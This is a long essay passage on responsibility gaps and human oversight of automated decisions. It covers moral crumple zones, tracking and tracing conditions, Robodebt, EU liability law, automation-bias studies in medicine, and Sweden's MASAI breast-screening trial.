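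The second half of this dilemma reaches its conclusion too quickly. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much someone should bear according to strong intuitions. Tigard removes the mismatch by rejecting the intuition, but a woman whose tumour went unnoticed may reasonably want an explanation and compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

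Tigard also argues that responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new technology, because people can hold designers to account afterwards and improve the system. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that debugging a faulty network doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products in the first place. *Find the Gap* (2024) is more sympathetic. It points out that people routinely hold each other responsible despite incomplete knowledge and control, and argues that this is justified because it helps them become more responsible. Holding developers to account could help them in the same way, even if they had limited control over a particular output.

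Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices. If two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor may be grateful to have a machine choose between them. But someone had to decide beforehand whether the machine would favour younger or sicker patients, so most of the burden has moved to whoever made that decision.

If Matthias is right, society must either keep learning machines out of high-stakes decisions or accept some harms for which nobody is to blame. If the sceptics are right, investigators should look harder for carelessness. Either side can support compensating victims. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the dispute to an older one about how much reactions such as resentment matter. People who think a victim needs someone to resent will still see a gap after the victim is compensated, while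 those who value blame mainly because it prevents harm will care more about whether the next version is safer.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody clearly deserves blame, people may blame someone anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Unlike the car part, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of its nearest operator.

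Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. As the angle grew more extreme, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the error by lowering the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

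The pilots made a serious mistake, but Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish argues that certification encourages this focus. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

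In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software misclassified her. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She had been looking down instead of at the road, so some blame seems fair. But Uber chose to keep the car's built-in emergency braking off whenever its own system was driving, and to rely on one person staying alert for hours with nothing to do but watch.

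Elish's study of a few famous accidents and their press coverage shows that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the public heard about it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Operators are probably most at risk of being blamed when a failure is sudden and public, and when they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

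A hospital or bank reviewer fits that description because the reviewer's name is on the file. A law that requires human review but doesn't ensure that reviewers have enough time or authority can therefore provide someone to blame without preventing errors. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) proposes closing gaps by having people voluntarily take responsibility, for instance when a radiologist defers to a system that no one can interpret. This is admirable if the hospital and the developer also take responsibility, but it carries the same danger of unfair blame if the radiologist does so alone.

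### Tracking and tracing: one loan officer

A better arrangement would match responsibility to control from the start. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for this, developed for weapons but intended to apply more widely. **Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. **Tracing** requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version, that person must understand what the system can and cannot do, know that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and be able to live up to that role.

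Suppose a loan officer called Clark handles applications that a bank's model has scored. A nurse who has returned to work after a year caring for her father applies for a car loan. The model treats the unpaid year as unemployment and gives her a low score. The bank refuses people with low scores because they are less likely to repay, but the nurse now has a permanent job.

Tracking depends on whether her job can affect the result. "The system" here includes the people in it, so the condition is met if Clark can consider her contract and approve the loan, even though the software doesn't take contracts into account. It isn't met if the bank forbids him to approve anyone below the cut-off, even if he sympathizes with her.

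Clark meets the tracing condition if he knows how the model treats unpaid years, understands that catching such cases is his job, and has the time and authority to do it. He doesn't meet it if he has 72 seconds for each file and no training. The bank's head of credit risk might meet it instead, if she knows about the flaw and can change the model or the policy. In that case, the nurse's complaint should go to her, and blaming Clark would make him a moral crumple zone.

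Having a person approve each case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think even an unsupervised self-driving car could be under meaningful control in a simple enough environment, such as a dedicated lane with machine-readable signs. Small loans with published terms may be the nearest equivalent in banking.

A weakness of tracking is that someone has to decide whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors, notes that the condition requires a choice of norms and values. A model that turned the nurse away because small loans earn too little would track the bank's reasons perfectly. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent list of conditions for meaningful human control, though 17 of the works it covered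 mentioned tracing and 12 mentioned tracking.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, for example, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Officials had previously investigated mismatches themselves, but now a computer sent letters asking people to explain them, sometimes for periods years earlier. If people didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the computer divided their annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

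But benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she would appear to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

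The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that using averages in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet a few months later indicated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, knew that the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the finding against him, and Campbell had denied deliberately misleading anyone. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, but the department continued the practice without appealing the rulings.

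This case does not fit Matthias's argument, because the software did not learn and anyone with a calculator could have predicted its results. It supports Königs, since the people who ignored warnings are blameworthy whatever technology they used. Even so, there was a serious gap in public accountability while the scheme was running. Recipients had to disprove debts that nobody could properly explain to them, and with responsibility spread across two departments and several ministers, they couldn't find out who was to blame. Only an inquiry with the power to compel evidence established who had known what, and it reported more than three years after the scheme ended.

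The recipients, who were closest to the failure, took much of the blame for it. Frontline staff also had to defend debts that some of them had warned managers about.

Robodebt clearly failed the tracking condition, because a person's income in each fortnight, the fact that mattered in law, often made no difference to the result. Whether it failed the tracing condition is less clear, because some senior people arguably had both the knowledge and the authority to stop the scheme, so an investigator could trace the harm to them. Tracing helps ensure that someone can answer for the harm, but it doesn't make that person act to prevent it.

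The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million in 2025. In 2024 Australia's public service regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. Taxpayers have so far paid far more than anyone who designed the scheme.

### Paying without blame

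The European Union already applies liability without blame to defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

Suppose an update makes a hospital's screening software miss a type of tumour it used to find. A patient whose cancer spreads as a result must show that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. A court deciding whether the software was defective must also consider the effects of the software's ability to keep learning, which addresses Matthias's main concern.

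The directive also lets a patient claim the full amount from any one of several companies liable for the same damage and leaves the companies to divide the cost. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that her claim is likely true.

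These rules are much less useful to borrowers and defendants. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so the nurse could not use the directive to challenge her refusal. It also does not normally apply to a hospital that only uses the software. Claims against the hospital or the doctor still depend mainly on national negligence rules.

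The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have closed part of this gap. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but they could have brought claims against the users of AI systems as well as their makers, including for harms such as discrimination in hiring. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A borrower who complains of a biased model must therefore rely on discrimination, privacy and consumer law, which vary in how much they help claimants prove their case.

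Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating liability as a complete solution, because a rich company may simply pay and carry on. This is a fair objection to relying on compensation alone, but a large enough bill can also lead a company to test its updates.

Even liability without fault can leave some victims without compensation. Screening software misses some cancers even when it performs as well as people are entitled to expect. Because such software is not defective, a woman whose cancer it missed might have no claim. Matthias noted that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A public fund could compensate her in the same way, without anyone having to prove fault or a defect.

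## Whether a human reviewer can catch an algorithm's errors

Rules that require human review are meant to prevent harm, whereas compensation comes after it. These rules are based on the assumption that a reviewer will notice when an algorithm is wrong. Reviewers catch some errors, but they also overturn correct outputs, so there can be more mistakes after review than before.

### The arithmetic of review

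Suppose a share *e* of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The term *e*(1 − *c*) represents the errors the reviewer misses, and (1 − *e*)*w* represents the errors the reviewer introduces. The table applies the formula to 2,000 loan applications and a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs.

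| Model's error rate | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 8 | 99 | 111 | 5.55% |
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 95 | 155 | 7.75% |
| 20% | 400 | 160 | 80 | 320 | 16% |

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which requires *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. This reviewer therefore helps only when the model is wrong more than about 11% of the time, and makes a more accurate model's results worse. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs to reduce errors.

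The formula gives every error equal weight, but some errors are often more harmful than others. In the 5% case, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 95, so review is still worthwhile if each corrected error is at least 2.4 times as harmful as each new one. That could easily be true in cancer screening, where the machine's errors might be missed tumours and the reviewer's might be unnecessary recalls. For a small loan, a wrong refusal and a wrong approval may be much closer in harm.

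It also assumes that a reviewer who spots an error knows the right answer. That holds if there are only two options, but a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one.

The values of *c* and *w* can also change. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will probably catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs. People also tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. If a provider cuts its model's error rate from 20% to 5%, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that accurate computer aids reduce the effect in mammography searches, while inaccurate ones lead people to miss more cancers.

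### Why reviewers go along with wrong outputs

Besides accepting wrong outputs, people with automation bias may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Anchoring, which is slightly different, is the influence of the first answer people see on their own answer. It can affect even someone who then examines the case carefully.

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting grades, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

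| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong | Error rate after review, if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the formula to the results, using the main set's 30% error rate. Only the very experienced radiologists made fewer errors than the fake AI would have made alone, by about one percentage point. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so the figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Some of the 12 scans may have been hard to grade anyway, and a wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer.

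A later study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used eye tracking and compared how ten readers from the English breast screening programme performed with and without a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, which they read first without AI and then with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

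On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. This may be because the tool gave each mark a score, and low scores reassured readers. On one normal scan where the marks scored 35 and 10 out of 100, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided, but only two did so with the tool. Readers using the tool corrected about 39% of each kind of error. Compared with reading unaided, the tool helped them avoid false alarms on these healthy cases but led them to miss nearly half of the cancers they would otherwise have found.

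*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the system has marked the area containing the tumour, but it makes the radiologist less likely to see a tumour in an unmarked area.

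People also defer to other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing the software with a colleague's opinion would therefore not remove the problem. This is a good reason for the German practice of having two radiologists read each scan independently.

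### A system that gradually fails

Some reviewers are there to notice when a system that used to work has broken down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of heartbeats. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 experienced physicians.

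Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had scripted the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the on-screen picture from a different recording as an extra clue.

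Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the first set, they would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice. Even if they accepted every wrong recommendation in that set, they must also have rejected at least 9% of the correct ones. In the last set, every recommendation was wrong, and participants overrode 58% of them, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

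Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The higher standard is that the person and the machine together do better than the machine alone, and the lower is that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed to meet the higher standard when the AI was good. When its reliability fell to 60% or less, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it, so they failed to meet the lower standard.

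Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 mentioned the decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This procedure is meant to prevent anchoring, but it brought no overall gain. In the last set, the people who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate, so they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

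The participants' confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read about a 96% accuracy rate took disagreement with the system as a sign that they were wrong. That would be reasonable if the figure were true, because a reviewer who disagrees with a very accurate system usually is wrong. For the same reason, a system's good record makes it hard to notice when it fails.

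The experiment was small, participants could not examine a patient, and few real systems fall to zero accuracy within an hour or so. Every participant also went through the sets in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The use of students does not readily explain the results, which stayed the same when the researchers accounted for work experience.

### Learning from what happens to patients

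Participants in the heartbeat experiment judged the system without learning which answers were right. A doctor who sees how patients fare should have a better chance of catching errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

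An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. Both groups recovered at the same rates, so the labels were meaningless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
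| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for the "highly sensitive" | 70 | 68 |
| Drug's rating for the "less sensitive" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians gave a useful drug to far fewer of the patients with the unfavourable label. Their stated attitudes towards AI made no detectable difference to how they treated patients. In the second experiment, physicians thought a drug that did nothing worked moderately well, and better for the group that the AI had favoured.

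The physicians' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Banks have the same problem, because they can't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. When reviewers follow a wrong output, they often never see the evidence that would have exposed the error.

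Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them that the system was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons are a fair defence of how the physicians treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

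Even a reviewer with good judgement will miss some faults, because they only show up across thousands of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could see that an alert was false, but they had no way to count the patients the model had missed.

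### Plausible advice from language models

A language model's explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI in 2026, describes a trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

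Physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 91%. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did. The average scores also include cases without errors, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points.

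The trial shows that a 20-hour course was not enough to make these physicians reliable reviewers. Because every participant had taken the course, it doesn't show whether the training was useless or prevented an even larger drop. The trial compared physicians who received flawed AI advice with physicians who received sound advice, and no group worked without AI. It therefore cannot show whether the physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, since part of the gap may come from sound advice helping the other group.

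### Good advice that people reject

Automation bias would do little harm if the machine were nearly always right, but people often fail to follow a machine even when it outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The physicians with access would have done much better by copying the model's answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't, but poor questions to the model and reluctance to abandon a first impression are both plausible reasons.

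Algorithm aversion is reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. In the formula, aversion raises *w* and automation bias lowers *c*. The same reviewer can have both if they trust the machine in the wrong cases.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

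Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion about physicians. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so a human check probably improves accuracy in fewer kinds of work now.

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public, recruited online, to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again, and which borrowers would default. Participants could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or an algorithm's, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. In a related experiment on bail that year, seeing a risk score improved people's predictions, but they were still less accurate than the score alone. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white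 defendants.

A reviewer can therefore add bias to a score as well as remove it. But people paid a small fee to click through cases lack the experience of a judge or loan officer and don't face the same consequences, so court and bank records are better evidence of what professionals do.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer must know enough to disagree with an algorithm to catch its errors, and people may lose that ability if a machine does most of their work, which is known as deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The system marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

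*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out 1,443 examinations without AI, and that the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI use caused the fall, it made doctors worse within months at the examinations they still did alone.

It is far from certain that the AI caused the decline, because the study did not assign examinations at random. Patients, workloads or the season may have differed between the two periods. Even if the AI was responsible, the endoscopists may have kept their skill but become less attentive without its marks, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI that met its criteria, and treats the result as an early signal.

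If the effect is real, tests at the launch of a system will overstate the value of review. If the reviewer in the table slips from catching 40% of errors to 30%, and the model is wrong 20% of the time, the error rate after review rises from 16% to 18%, even though the model has not changed. Trainees might also never acquire the skill, and a comparison of experienced endoscopists cannot detect that.

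### From written cases to practice

Most of these experiments used recordings, stored images or written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models for diagnosis also used fixed texts or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A doctor in a clinic can ask another question, order a test or see the patient again, any of which may reveal an error that would stay hidden in a written case.

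Experiments also contain far more errors than most working systems do. Planted mistakes made up 30% of the main set in the BI-RADS experiment and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. It's unclear whether reviewers would do better or worse in practice. Frequent errors should make people suspicious, so reviewers might catch an even smaller share when errors are rare. But researchers often choose errors that are hard to spot, and an ordinary malfunction may be more obvious.

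Experiments also leave out the pressures of work. Participants don't have a waiting room full of patients or an employer who counts overrides, and nobody can sue them. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept the output regardless of whether it is right.

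*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they would have caught its errors.

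People can show automation bias and still get better results overall with AI. In breast screening, radiologists who work with AI find more cancers, even if they miss some they would have seen alone. The experiments on automation bias are therefore a poor guide to how many patients AI harms or helps, but they are much better evidence that a qualified person can look at an output and miss its errors.

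### Remedies that researchers have tried

Requiring reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's has had mixed results. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested measures of this kind, called "cognitive forcing", on members of the public making decisions about food. The measures reduced how often people followed wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective versions least. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit in a task involving heartbeats.

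Asking reviewers to answer before they see the algorithm's output at least records what they thought beforehand. When the two answers disagree, a hospital could send both to a second person without saying which came from the algorithm. This would protect correct first answers from reviewers who lose confidence in them, which asking for a first answer did not do on its own.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of them contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other language models.

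Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The gain is probably real but could be small. Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light also relies on three other models to check the first, so the gain isn't due to the physicians alone. If all four models made the same mistake, the light would be green and the physician might become more confident in the wrong answer.

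Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that an explanation produced after the fact can increase trust without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Participants ranged from members of the public to primary care physicians. Wrong answers misled those with clinical training much less than those without it, but still misled some of them. Explanations seem to be most useful to people who already know enough to find the flaws in them.

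Motivation and feedback can also help people find rare targets, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The feedback in those experiments was false, which would hardly be acceptable in a hospital. A hospital could instead give its radiologists true feedback on planted errors, and use the same errors to measure *c*. To measure *w*, it would also have to plant cases that the system got right.

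Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share the work of detecting malfunctions, since they can monitor results across many patients while a busy doctor sees one at a time. A hospital or bank that knows its error rates can also choose which cases to review. Suppose the model that makes 100 errors in 2,000 cases makes 80 of them in 400 cases it marks as uncertain. If the reviewer from the table checks only those 400, they correct 32 errors and introduce 16, which leaves 84. The error rate is then 4.2%, compared with 5% with no review and 7.75% if the reviewer checks every case. This depends on the model's ability to identify doubtful cases, and it leaves 20 errors among the 1,600 cases that no one checks.

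## Human decisions in healthcare

A clinician decides what is wrong with a patient and how to treat it, but the care the patient gets often also depends on whether an insurer decides to pay. Most rules for clinicians are written on the assumption that a doctor will make the decision, and they contain little about how carefully the doctor must make it. Rules for insurers are more specific because reporters and patients have accused insurers of having doctors sign refusals that software had in effect already made.

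### What the rules ask of clinicians

The World Health Organization advises in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It recommends "human warranty", in which clinicians and patients help evaluate an AI system during its development and people keep supervising it once it is in use. To deal with the problem of many hands, it suggests holding everyone who develops or deploys the system jointly responsible, so that all of them have a reason to take care.

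The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, wants a licensed physician to make the final decision. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", used in the title of the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, because it thinks software should add to a doctor's judgement and not replace it. The American Medical Association (AMA) holds the same position, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Both organisations represent doctors, so their agreement may partly reflect the job protection that Crootof and colleagues describe.

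Neither these positions nor UNESCO's rule on diagnosis and treatment is binding on hospitals. The binding rules are mainly licensing laws, which restrict the practice of medicine to qualified people, and device laws, which control what software a company may sell. In the European Union, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale.

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program depends partly on the clinician's role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, and if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the program. A program that suggests a drug and cites the supporting guideline may qualify, but mammography software doesn't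 because it analyses images. Letting doctors check the reasoning is a weak safeguard, since trained physicians in the Pakistan trial were misled by advice they were free to check.

The FDA doesn't always require a human decision. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist having to interpret it.

### What the clinician sees, records and tells the patient

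Suppose a radiologist is reading a CT scan of a patient's head after a fall, and software has flagged a possible bleed. She typically sees a mark on the image and perhaps a score, but no reasons she could evaluate. She examines the marked area, considers the patient's symptoms and any earlier scans, and signs a report. The emergency doctor acts on that report as her decision, however briefly she looked at the scan.

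*Radiologist burnout*, a review, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. A lawyer can then discover that the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who depart from an AI recommendation should document why. Doctors who follow one need only be prepared to give a rationale, so those who disagree with the software again have more paperwork. A more useful record would include the software's version and output, what the doctor thought before seeing the output, and the reason for the final decision, whether or not the doctor followed the software.

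What patients are told about the use of AI in their care depends on where they live. Since 2025, California has required clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a person. Neither is required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, and separately to review the records it creates. Texas's approach is better in this respect, because patients whose doctor barely glanced at the output have the most reason to know that AI was used. But patients would learn almost nothing from a line on an admission form saying that the hospital may use AI.

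### The Swedish breast-screening trial

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using software to set how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The developer had calibrated the system to give about a tenth of scans a score of 10.

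In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists could see the software's risk score throughout. If the score was 8 or higher, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them. They were also told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

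*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
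| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI procedure would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with the procedure, 82 compared with 93, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The procedure passed because the whole interval was below the 20% limit, but the apparent fall could easily be due to chance.

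The rise in sensitivity is firmer but harder to interpret. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the view that the cancers were caught earlier, because most of the additional ones were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable guess, but two years of follow-up is too short to confirm it.

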